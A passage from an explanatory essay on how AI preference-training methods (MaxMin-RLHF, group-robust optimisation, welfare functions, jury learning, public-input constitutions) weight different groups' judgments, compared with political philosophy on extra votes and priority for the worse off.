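First, the developer sorts the raters into groups using only their clicks. The algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own raters' clicks and reassigns everyone, repeating both steps until the groups settle. Then the developer trains the language model in rounds. In each round, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score, and adjusts the language model to raise that group's score. The aim is to make the lowest group score as high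 as possible, which Chakraborty and colleagues take from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. This is the first step of leximin, applied to groups of raters.

The first MaxMin-RLHF experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. A majority group, with 80 per cent of the data, preferred positive reviews, and a minority group preferred short ones. Both groups were simulated, the majority by a sentiment classifier and the minority by a rule that picks the shorter text. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

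The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the human raters from written descriptions of their tastes. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the choices of one group with 67 per cent accuracy and the other with 70 per cent. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than chance.

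GPT-4 also compared the finished models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. On one of three datasets, the model given ordinary training on the ten-to-one data won 55 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's, so the training had made it worse by the minority's standards. The model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5 per cent by the majority's standards and 60 per cent by the minority's.

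That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting raters who were evenly split between the two groups. A fairer comparison is with ordinary training on evenly split data, which had win rates of 56 and 52 per cent. MaxMin-RLHF still did better for both groups, in this dataset and the other two, but only by about 1 to 8 points. The test used 50 prompts and simulated raters, so it shows that the algorithm works as designed but provides little evidence of how real minorities would fare.

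### Group robust preference optimisation

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains the language model directly on raters' comparisons, without a reward model. The developer must know each rater's group beforehand, and the prompt includes a label for it, so the model can learn to answer different groups differently.

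For each comparison, training computes a *loss*, which is large when the model favours the answer that the rater rejected. Ordinary direct training minimises the average loss, whereas Ramesh and colleagues minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest. Their algorithm gives every group a weight. Whenever it draws a comparison from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It adjusts the model in proportion to that group's new weight. The algorithm also corrects for group size, so a group is not disadvantaged by having few comparisons.

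Ramesh and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a small open model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred one and another random answer as the rejected one. Compared with ordinary training, their method lowered the worst group's loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between groups. However, the data left out the preferences of people who disagreed with their country's most popular answer.

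The algorithm gave the most weight to the second and fifth groups. If the groups are numbered in the order Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan is by far the richest of the five. The model's accuracy was low for both groups before this stage of training, and the researchers conclude that the base model was inherently worse at predicting their answers. A high loss shows that a model predicts a group's answers badly, which may have nothing to do with poverty.

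A high loss can reflect disagreement within a group. If a group's raters split evenly on every pair, no model can get its average loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) under the usual logistic formula. If nine in ten agree on every pair, the lowest possible loss is about 0.33. The algorithm will keep giving weight to the divided group even when that group's loss can't go any lower.

The groups can also be subjects such as mathematics and physics. Ramesh and colleagues suggest using the method this way to stop a model from neglecting the hardest subject. Siththaranjan and colleagues took a similar approach with a dataset in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones. Their reward model predicted a range of scores for each answer, and they judged answers by the bottom of that range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model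 scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for their method. This is a sensible safety measure that protects whichever standard an answer meets least well, but it need not involve any disadvantaged person.

### Welfare functions for several parties

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, come closest to the welfare economists' approach. They estimate a separate reward function for each *party*, which can be a person or a stakeholder group. They then choose one model for everybody by putting the parties' expected rewards into a social welfare function.

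They illustrate the advantage of separate reward functions with three options. Half the population values A at 1, C at slightly less than 1, and B at 0. The other half values B at 1, C at slightly less than 1, and A at 0. All three options tie in the pooled comparisons, so a model trained on them picks at random and earns an average reward below 2/3. With separate reward functions, the developer can see that C is nearly perfect for both halves.

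Zhong and colleagues focus on three welfare functions. The utilitarian function is the average of the parties' rewards. The Nash function is their geometric mean, which falls sharply when any party's reward is close to zero. The egalitarian function is the lowest reward. Because the data are limited, the algorithm scores each candidate model using the least favourable reward functions that fit the comparisons. They prove that the result approaches the best achievable welfare as the number of comparisons grows, provided the parties' rewards share an underlying structure and the comparisons cover a wide enough range of cases.

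These guarantees assume that every party counts equally, which Zhong and colleagues call a modelling and normative choice. They also take the zero point of the rewards as given. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a party's scores doesn't change any predicted click. However, it can change which model maximises welfare, as the researchers acknowledge in a later version of their work.

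### A majority of 90 and a minority of 10

Suppose 100 people, 90 in group A and 10 in group B, rate two versions of an assistant, p and q. The figures are each group's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Group A (90 raters) | Group B (10 raters) | Average rater | Less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version p | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.3 |
| Version q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.6 |

A developer who averages over raters picks p, while one who maximises the minimum picks q and would still pick q if B had one member and A had a million. To get q from an average, the developer would have to count each member of B more than six times.

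The choice of parties can matter more than the choice of welfare function. The next table applies Zhong and colleagues' three functions, first with each rater and then with each group as a party.

| Welfare function | 100 raters as parties | Two groups as parties |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (average) | p, 0.84 to 0.69 | q, 0.65 to 0.60 |
| Nash (geometric mean) | p, 0.81 to 0.69 | q, 0.65 to 0.52 |
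| Egalitarian (lowest) | q, 0.6 to 0.3 | q, 0.6 to 0.3 |

With two parties, even the utilitarian function, which gives no priority to low rewards, picks q because B has a tenth of the raters but now gets half the weight. Each member of B therefore counts nine times as much as each member of A. A developer who lists the parties this way gives B extra voice, even if the developer calls the method utilitarian.

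The choice also depends on the zero point. If the developer adds 0.5 to both of B's figures, B still prefers q by the same amount, but the lowest figure is now 0.8 under p and 0.7 under q, so maximin picks p. The developer cannot tell from clicks alone which set of figures is right. If raters report their satisfaction directly, they can exploit the method. Group A could claim that its satisfaction with q is 0.2, which would make p the maximin choice.

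These calculations don't use the raters' circumstances. B might consist of benefit claimants like Ana, who find p's instant decisions useless, or of ten wealthy residents who use the assistant for planning applications and find its replies too plain. Maximin picks q in both cases. In the second case, this makes the assistant worse for everyone else, including Ana, to satisfy the wealthy residents.

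### Comparing each group with its own best

Maximin also has a problem with people who are hard to please. Suppose q is replaced with a version r that satisfies A at 0.5 and B at 0.35. Maximin prefers r to p, so 90 people lose 0.4 each and 10 people gain 0.05 each. A developer could avoid this by comparing each group's satisfaction with the highest that group could have had. B gets 0.30 of a possible 0.35 under p, or about 86%, while A gets 0.5 of a possible 0.9 under r, or about 56%. By this standard p is better.

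Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use a benchmark of this kind in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They extend Gölz and colleagues' guarantee from the whole population to every group on a list, including overlapping groups. Their method can give different answers to users in different groups. They contrast it with Ramesh and colleagues' method, which limits the largest training loss but does not guarantee each group a result close to its own best.

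They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring the results with other people's ratings. The groups included people of certain ages, people with coffee expertise and people who work from home. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population and 1.12 with coffees picked at random. Nash learning for the whole population raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than a random choice would have. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen characters. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.07 with their method, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with random choice.

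Both tests involve choosing from a short, fixed list of options, so they do not show how the method would work on a language model that writes freely. The method also works best where people can have different things. A coffee drinker loses nothing when someone else gets a darker roast, but the city has only one benefits office, so Ana and Ben cannot each have the staffing policy they prefer.

### The four tests

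The tests from the comparison of votes and wellbeing can show what these methods respond to. Let B be the claimants, p the version that decides claims instantly, and q the version that offers a caseworker.

In the contradiction test, the claimants' lives stay the same but they click for p, and all four training methods follow the clicks. Ordinary training favors p even more strongly than before. MaxMin-RLHF and the welfare functions of Zhong and colleagues also favor p, because the reward model for B now scores p above q. The method of Ramesh and colleagues trains the model to give claimants p, since that is the answer they clicked.

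To apply the no-stake test, suppose the assistant also answers tourists' questions about museums. Ordinary training counts the claimants' clicks on these questions like anyone else's. The other three methods can give claimants extra influence here. MaxMin-RLHF finds the lowest group by averaging over all questions, then adjusts the model towards that group on all of them. Ramesh and colleagues' method likewise weights each group across the whole dataset. With the Nash function, a gain to a party with a low overall reward counts for more, whatever question it comes from. So if the assistant serves claimants badly on benefits questions, they get more say about museums, much as Ana's three fixed votes gave her more say about parking permits.

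The improvement test has two versions. If the claimants all find good jobs but click as before, nothing changes under any of the methods. If their lives stay hard but they become the more satisfied group, MaxMin-RLHF switches to the group that is now least satisfied, and the Nash function gives the claimants less weight. The weights of Ramesh and colleagues shift more slowly because they depend on cumulative losses. So the extra influence fades with improvement, as it does under prioritarianism, but only improvement in satisfaction with the assistant counts.

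None of these methods can account for claimants who give no ratings. MaxMin-RLHF can't form a group from them, and the other two methods have no data from which to estimate a loss or a reward. The methods do help people who give few ratings. Ramesh and colleagues' correction for group size is designed for a group with few comparisons, which a larger group would outweigh in ordinary training.

These results largely support the view that the methods have the form of a welfare function but take people's judgments as input. In practice, they give extra voice to whichever group is least satisfied with the model. This extra voice is unusual because no group holds it permanently, and it passes to a new group when the old one catches up. Unless a developer treats groups as parties, nobody announces how many votes each group gets. Someone in group A who wanted to know how much less her clicks counted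 would have to ask for the weights at each stage of training.

### Satisfaction as a proxy for wellbeing

A defender of these methods can reply that satisfying people's preferences is a fair proxy for improving their lives. Some philosophers hold that a good life consists in getting what one wants, and economists routinely infer people's welfare from their choices. A developer who rejected the proxy would also have to decide what is good for users without relying on what they say, which risks the paternalism that worried Sen.

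The reply works best when people rate answers to their own questions about something important to them. If Ana rates the assistant after a month of using it for her claim, a low rating is good evidence that it is failing her. But the rating is evidence about only one part of her life. To apply maximin, the developer needs to know who is worst off, which requires knowing people's level of wellbeing as well as the assistant's effect on it. A rich user, for example, may get nothing from the assistant and still have an excellent life.

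Suppose the assistant raises each person's wellbeing by up to 10 points, in proportion to their satisfaction. Without the assistant, A's members would be at 20 and B's at 80 in the first case, and A's would be at 60 and B's at 10 in the second.

| | Group A (90 people) | Group B (10 people) | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy minority, p | 29 | 83 | p |
| Wealthy minority, q | 27 | 86 | |
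| Poor minority, p | 69 | 13 | |
| Poor minority, q | 67 | 16 | q |

Satisfaction with each version is the same in both cases, so MaxMin-RLHF would pick q both times. Leximin picks q only when the minority is poor. The sum of square roots picks p even then, by about 784 to 777, because choosing q over p would lose 90 people two points each and gain only 10 people three each. A developer can therefore give poor minorities extra welfare weight without adopting maximin, the most extreme form of that weighting.

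To make the welfare reading true, a developer would need data such as income, health and housing, which could give an estimate of how people's lives are going, preferably with less reliance on reported contentment, since people may have adapted to hardship. The developer would also need follow-up data on what the assistant's answers did, such as whether Ana's claim was paid correctly, and data on people who are affected but never rate anything, such as her children. Click data contains few of these facts, and collecting them would raise privacy questions.

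### Preferences about other people's lives

Even complete data on satisfaction would include people's preferences about what others will have, which do not belong in a measure of wellbeing. In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these *external preferences* and distinguished them from *personal preferences*, which concern what a person will have or enjoy themselves. He argued that a utilitarian calculation should leave out external preferences, because including them makes how much a person gets depend partly on whether others like or respect them.

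Suppose B's ten members never claim benefits and dislike p because it is polite and generous to claimants. For that reason alone, their satisfaction is 0.3 under p and 0.6 under the curter q. Maximin treats their disapproval as a deprivation and picks q. If the developer counted only how well the assistant handled their own questions, their satisfaction might be 0.8 under both. The lowest figure would then be 0.8 under p and 0.7 under q, so maximin would pick p. Ordinary training would let the majority outweigh these ten people, so hostile external preferences held by only a few people are more dangerous under maximin.

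Kind external preferences raise a different problem, which is double counting. If Ben clicks for human help because he worries about claimants, a welfare calculation that already includes Ana's loss would count part of that loss twice. His click is proper as a vote, though, since voters are supposed to consider other people. A developer therefore has to know whether the clicks are being used to calculate welfare or as votes before deciding whether to keep Ben's.

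Developers could ask users whether an answer helped them, which concerns their own interest, and also whether the assistant should answer other people that way, which calls for a judgment.

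## AI projects that choose whose judgments count for more

MaxMin-RLHF and similar methods shift influence between groups during training, without anyone setting each group's share. In other AI projects, people decide beforehand how much each person's or group's judgment will count. One of these projects, at a food charity, used unequal votes and also favoured poor neighbourhoods, so it illustrates the difference between extra decision voice and extra welfare weight.

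### Voting models at a food charity

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe their work with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens call the charity when they have surplus food. A dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, and someone had to decide how to balance short drives against recipients' need.

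The researchers put that decision to 23 participants (counting a couple who took part together as one): the three staff who oversee donations, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each participant chose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in up to eight features, including travel time, the poverty rate and median income of the neighbourhood, access to fresh food, and the number of weeks since the last donation. Software used 40 to 50 of these choices to estimate how many points the participant implicitly gave each feature. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed the study, ten chose to be represented by the model the software had learned from their choices, and five chose their own rule.

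For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available organisations. The software combines the rankings by Borda count, which gives an organisation one point each time a model ranks another organisation below it. The dispatcher sees the twelve organisations with the highest totals and makes the final choice.

The votes are unequal. The researchers asked participants how much say each group should have, and all but one wanted it to depend on the group's role. The researchers averaged the answers and divided each group's votes evenly among its members.

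| Group | Models | Share with equal votes | Share participants chose | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

Participants favoured the staff because they run the service and know the most about it. Mill also justified extra votes by competence, which is a different ground from being badly off. Donors, whose involvement ends once the food leaves their premises, got the least weight, and they agreed with this. People from recipient organisations were the closest the process came to including the people who eat the food, and they got a smaller share than equal votes would have given them.

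The clients who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for the clients, and planned to include clients in a later version. Participants who reported their household income averaged $65,700.

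### What the votes did and what the poverty rate did

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. The dispatchers had given the less favoured half of the organisations about 5 per cent of the donations, and the algorithm gave that half about 20 per cent. Under the algorithm, the median donation went to a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 21.6 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent under the dispatchers. The median drive fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

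All the participants gave priority to areas with more poverty and less access to fresh food, so the algorithm would have favoured poor neighbourhoods under any division of votes. The unequal votes probably weakened this preference. According to *WeBuildAI*, staff gave much more weight to travel time and the last donation than to anything else, while the other groups treated most features as about equally important. Raising the staff's share of the vote from 13 to 46 per cent would therefore tend to shorten drives, spread donations around and send somewhat less to the poorest areas. The size of this effect is unknown because the researchers compared their algorithm with dispatchers and with random choice, but not with a version that used equal votes. One volunteer was troubled that the staff's models gave so little weight to poverty, income and food access, and she trusted the charity less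 afterwards.

The points for poverty resemble extra welfare weight because they depend on the recipients' circumstances, regardless of what the recipients say. But they have the same ambiguity as the 1.3 in the Green Book, because a participant might favour a poor area for prioritarian reasons or because a meal does more good there. The features also describe neighbourhoods, so a destitute family in a prosperous district gets no priority.

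*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) later used the models of 18 participants as utility functions in simulations of a method for learning a social welfare function from data. This is convenient for testing an algorithm but would be a mistake in a real decision. A grocer's score for a food pantry reflects where the grocer thinks the food should go, not how well the grocer's life is going. A welfare function that gave priority to the lowest score would therefore help whichever participant disagreed most with the allocation, who could easily be the grocer.

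*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that in AI systems built from many contributed models, the models could rank options and combine their rankings by Borda count, as at the food charity. The researchers did not try this, and they assembled and ran their own systems centrally. They add that votes could be weighted by how much each model contributes. Such weighting would probably favour organisations with good data and skilled engineers over people like Ana.

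### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer set each group's share directly. Its example is software that detects toxic comments on social media. Developers usually train such software on ratings from paid annotators, and its output reflects the majority view. With jury learning, the developer instead fills twelve seats by description, for instance four Black women, four conservatives and four people of any kind. The software draws annotators who match, predicts how each would rate a new comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and averages the predictions. It does this for 100 randomly drawn juries and takes the median. A comment that scores 1 or more counts as toxic.

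A group's influence therefore depends on how many seats it has, not on its share of the population. If Ana's city used a jury to decide whether the benefits assistant's replies were respectful, it could give claimants six of the twelve seats even if they were a twentieth of the population.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed sixteen of the designs. White annotators gave 74 per cent of the ratings in the original training data, after the researchers adjusted for the categories in the study. The non-White share was 2.9 times as large in the moderators' juries, rising from about a quarter to about three quarters. Some moderators said they gave more seats to groups with relevant experience. Others mentioned groups that had suffered historical harm or that the sample comments targeted. These reasons resemble the arguments that knowledge,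 compensation and stakes justify extra voice.

On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6 per cent of an ordinary classifier's decisions. Reversals were more common where annotators disagreed. Two annotators rating the same comment disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time where the juries reversed the decision, and 37.2 per cent where they did not.

Extra voice does not account for all of the 13.6 per cent, because the two systems also differ in how they predict ratings. When the researchers used both to predict the average rating of ten annotators from the original data, jury learning was off by 0.27 points and the ordinary classifier by 0.41. Some decisions would presumably have changed even if the moderators had kept the original mix of annotators. To isolate the effect of changing who holds the jury seats, the researchers would have to run the same system with both mixes of annotators.

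The developer can also vary the seats by topic, for example reserving six for women when a comment is about sexual harassment. This comes closer to stake-weighted voting, whereas a jury with the same make-up for every comment works like fixed extra votes. However, the topic is only a rough guide to who has a stake, and the developer has to write the rule that assigns seats by topic.

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose a jury of racists or leave out the people a decision affects most. They recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that people can object to it, much as American lawyers can challenge the removal of a juror. People would then know how much each group's ratings count but have no power to change the jury.

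### Public input on a model's rules

In other projects, members of the public help write a model's rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, after a trial without the screening produced poor data. This may have excluded some people who have little access to technology but could still be affected by it.

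Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted to agree, disagree or pass on one another's proposals. Nobody had extra votes, but the researchers did not simply count the votes. They used software to sort participants into two opinion groups based on their voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. They then scored each proposal by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

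score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring proposals until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the rules that Anthropic used for its Claude models. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. A proposal supported by everyone in the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller group would score 0.70 and fail, despite support from about 90 per cent of participants. A proposal with 86 per cent support in each group would score 0.74 and pass. Passing therefore required support from both groups, and either could block a proposal by withholding enough support. This is similar to Young's veto for oppressed groups, except that the opinion groups are made up of people who vote alike, whether rich or poor.

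*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose would govern. That description is not quite right for a minority large enough to form one of the two groups, but it is fair for small minorities. If benefit claimants make up 3 per cent of each group and all reject a proposal that everyone else accepts, the proposal scores 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, and passes easily.

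Equal votes still produced a rule that favours a disadvantaged group. Under this rule, the model should choose answers that are accessible and flexible for people with disabilities. Anthropic's own rules had nothing so specific. Disabled participants did not need extra votes to get this rule, because enough other people agreed with it.

The researchers kept control of the remaining steps. They wrote 21 opening proposals, removed duplicates and irrelevant proposals, merged similar ones, and reworded those that remained as instructions. They then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. However, the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its rules, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow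 particular principles. A person may therefore have more influence on the written rules than on the chatbot.

For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind recruited 44 people from four groups with a history of marginalisation in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 people of Southeast Asian descent. The members of each group met in two separate online focus groups to discuss chatbot replies that the researchers had selected because they were debatably offensive. The researchers wanted to learn what participants considered offensive and why, which they thought surveys and votes reveal poorly.

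The researchers analysed the discussions and turned them into a set of rules, without having participants vote on disagreements. They asked experts on each community to review the rules, then compared them with three sets of rules from AI developers. Only marginalised groups took part, so they had all the influence within the project, but their influence beyond it depends on whether a developer adopts the rules. The project selected people by group and deliberately included a range of household incomes, so some participants may have been comfortably off.

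For its collective alignment work in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI then decided which differences called for a change, so the public's answers were advisory however the company weighted them.

*Report InclusiveAI* describes randomised experiments on how the voting method and the distribution of voting power affect marginalised groups' input on stereotypes in the images that OpenAI's DALL·E produces.

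### More respondents or more influence

Developers sometimes *over-sample* a small group, recruiting more of its members than its share of the population would suggest. People can easily mistake this for extra voice. Suppose claimants are 5 per cent of a city's residents, and four in five of them prefer X, the option with human help, compared with two in five of the other residents. The city surveys 1,000 people and can recruit and count them in three ways.

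| Survey | Claimants surveyed | Margin of error for claimants | Overall support for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sample | 50 | ±11 points | 42% |
| Over-sample, adjusted to the population | 500 | ±3.5 points | 42% |
| Over-sample, everyone counted equally | 500 | ±3.5 points | 60% |

In the second survey, the city measures claimants' views much more precisely but scales their answers back to 5 per cent of the total. Y wins, as it does in the proportional sample. In the third survey, the city skips this adjustment, so claimants make up half of the total and X wins. The average claimant then has 19 times as much influence as the average non-claimant.

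A developer who over-samples claimants for ordinary reward-model training is in the third position, perhaps without realising it, because the training counts every comparison equally. In jury learning, extra annotators from a group improve the predictions for that group but do not change its number of seats. The group still needs enough annotators to fill those seats, and the software does not let developers select groups that are too small. In the moderators' juries, the researchers had to drop about 4 per cent of the requested descriptions for this reason.

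In group-aware consensus, the sizes of the groups do not affect the score once the groups are fixed, so 50 claimants in a group of their own would have as much influence as 500. But the software finds the groups from patterns in the votes. Fifty claimants among 1,000 people would probably be placed in a larger group, while 500 might form their own. Over-sampling claimants could therefore give them extra voice indirectly, by changing which groups the software finds.

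Better estimates can be useful even if nobody gets extra influence. If the city learns that most claimants want human help because the software misreads irregular earnings, it can correct its estimate of Ana's wellbeing under Y.

### Applying the four tests

At the food charity, the four tests give different results for the participants and the clients. Participants from the recipient organisations have a voice, because their models would have voted the other way if they had made the opposite choices. The rankings would stay the same even if a pantry's clients asked for the food to go elsewhere. When a neighbourhood becomes less poor, its pantries lose priority as soon as someone updates the data, but every participant keeps the same number of votes. The clients are silent throughout, and those in poor areas benefit anyway. They are like people with extra welfare weight, apart from the doubts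 about what the poverty points mean. On the no-stake test, the votes behave like fixed extra votes, because one of the eight people from recipient organisations worked at an animal shelter, and that person's model counts as much as a pantry director's when it ranks pantries.

Jury learning gives extra decision voice, because the verdict depends on the jurors' ratings regardless of how their lives go. A group whose circumstances improve keeps its jury seats until the developer removes them. If the same jury judges every comment, jurors also influence verdicts on comments that don't affect them. People who have never rated a comment cannot be on a jury. The public-input projects also respond to what participants say, and they count the interests of people who don't take part only if a participant speaks for them.

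The silence test gives an odd result for participants in the first two systems, because software votes for them. Eight of the 23 participants at the food charity left the study early, but the final algorithm still includes their models. If Ana were ill on polling day, such a model could vote for her. It would also keep voting for X after she had changed her mind, until someone retrained it.

### Predicted votes

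A simulated vote is a prediction of what a person would decide. She has not decided anything. The prediction can also be wrong. At the food charity, the researchers tested the learned models of 14 participants on 50 new choices each. The models matched 83 per cent of the answers on average, but only 56 per cent for one volunteer, which is little better than tossing a coin. (Participants whose learned model did badly could use their own rule instead.)

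*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), a forerunner of the food project, dealt with dilemmas for self-driving cars. It argues that much of the noise in individual models cancels out when the system combines them. This works if the errors are random, but not if the models misjudge many members of a group in the same way. Gordon and colleagues say that their median over 100 juries has the same weakness. Ordinary classifiers already make errors of this kind. The one in Gordon and colleagues' tests was off by 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.87 for White ones, and jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60.

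Most of the improvement came from each annotator's own past ratings. Across all annotators, the ordinary classifier's average error was 0.90 points. A version of jury learning given people's groups but not their individual records had an error of 0.81, and the full version 0.61. So software given only the information that a juror is a Black woman predicts her ratings not much better than software given no information about her. A city that simulated "a benefit claimant" from survey averages would be relying on this weaker, group-based prediction.

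It can also be unclear which judgment the software should predict. One member of the charity's staff wrote a scoring rule that favoured poor areas, but her choices between pairs of recipients put more weight on practical matters such as travel time. She decided that the learned model was more realistic and used it to cast her votes. A man from a recipient organisation chose his own rule because he thought policy should follow from principles, even though the rule matched only 76 per cent of his new answers and his learned model matched 90 per cent. Both had considered the question carefully, but the staff member's choice mattered about five times as much, because her model had 15.3 votes and his had 3.

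An accurate prediction of Ana's vote may do almost as well as the vote itself if the aim of extra voice is to use claimants' knowledge or protect their interests. It does much worse if the aim is to share political power, because the developer holds the model and Ana exercises none. The participants at the food charity are an intermediate case. They examined their models, chose between two versions and could retrain them, so the models resemble proxy voters with written instructions. The annotators in jury learning had rated comments for an earlier study of how people's views of toxic content differ, and they never saw the comments on which the software later voted in their names.

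A predicted voter can also choose only among the options it is given. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that participation based on individual preferences may hold back distributive justice, and calls for more expressive forms of participation. In the city, a model of Ana can only rank X and Y, however many votes it has. Ana herself might suggest that the software handle simple claims like Ben's and pass complicated ones like hers to a caseworker.

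## Equal say over a rule that favours the worse off

The city can give Ana's wellbeing extra weight without giving her extra votes. Ana, Ben and Cal could each have one vote on the rule for comparing options, such as the plain sum of wellbeing or the sum of square roots. If they choose square roots, which favours whoever is worse off, the city applies that rule and keeps X. The Americans who helped to write a chatbot's rules did something similar when they agreed, with one vote each, that the chatbot should be accessible to disabled people.

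### Rawls on unequal votes

Rawls combined equal votes with priority for the least advantaged. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes his two principles of justice. The first gives everyone an equal right to basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, freedom of speech and the vote. The second covers opportunities and inequalities, and includes the difference principle. The first takes precedence, so a government may not restrict anyone's basic liberties to raise the incomes of the poorest.

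This seems to rule out extra votes for anyone, but Estlund, in *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, argues that Rawls treated one person, one vote as a presumption that good enough reasons can override. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls discussed Mill's extra votes for educated people and wrote that plural voting "may be perfectly just". On Estlund's reading, Rawls could say this because he valued the vote mainly as a way to protect other liberties.

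Rawls's condition is that people with fewer votes would accept the inequality because it gives their other liberties greater protection. A higher income is not enough. If the city gives Ana three votes, leaving Ben and Cal with fewer, it has to show that the change makes Ben's and Cal's other liberties safer. Ana's 15 points of wellbeing do not help it pass this test, although a prioritarian rule would count them heavily. Extra votes might pass the test in some cases. Suppose the benefits office wants to search claimants' phones, and would later extend the searches to all residents. If claimants' extra votes stop the scheme, Ben is safer too. But most decisions about benefits have no such effect on Ben's liberties.

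Estlund suggests considering extra votes for groups whose liberties or interests are under lasting threat. He has in mind societies with a history of injustice, which he thinks include most existing ones. He would justify the votes by the better decisions they lead to, not as compensation. This proposal fits Ana's situation more closely, but Ben could still ask which of his own liberties would be safer, and the city might have no answer.

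Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* (1993) adds an obstacle, because it holds that a justification for basic political arrangements has no force for citizens who reject it on reasonable grounds. Estlund thinks people could reasonably dispute any test of who votes more competently, since education, for example, correlates with race and class. They could also dispute any test of who is badly off enough to deserve extra votes. With equal votes, the city needs no such test before voting, though it will need wellbeing figures afterwards if residents adopt a rule that uses them.

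Estlund notes that Beitz and Krishnamurthy appear to doubt his interpretation of Rawls. He also cites a later passage in which Rawls wrote that political procedures should mirror the fair representation people have when they choose principles of justice in his thought experiment. Estlund thinks that passage does not fit the rest of Rawls's theory.

### Equal votes and unequal influence

If Ben can pay for a campaign and Ana cannot, their equal votes will not give them equal influence. Rawls therefore required the political liberties to have *fair value*, meaning that people have roughly equal means of using them. A city could work towards this by capping donations and paying for every candidate's leaflets. Guerrero's scheme gives weaker votes to people who have more power outside the polling booth, whereas fair value limits what wealth can do in politics. Fair value would bring Ana closer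 to an equal say without giving her more than that.

Estlund argues that fair value does not itself require equal votes, because it concerns people's means of using whatever votes they have. In an earlier article, *Political Quality* (2000), he questioned equal influence more broadly. He argued that more political discussion can lead to better decisions, even if some people contribute more than others. In his example, citizens can buy campaign vouchers at rising prices, $50 for the first and $87.50 for the second. The plan is meant to raise political input at every level, including the lowest. Ana would then take part more than before, but Ben's input could grow faster. The city's decisions might be better informed as a result, but Ana's influence relative to Ben's is what matters to her when they are in conflict.

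### An AI trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to share out money in a way that players with one vote each would choose. They put online players into groups of four. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. Players decided how many coins to pay into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a sharing rule divided it among the players.

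The table shows what three such rules would pay if the player with 10 coins gave 5 and three players with 2 coins each gave everything. The fund would grow from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Sharing rule | Payout to the richest player | Payout to each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 |

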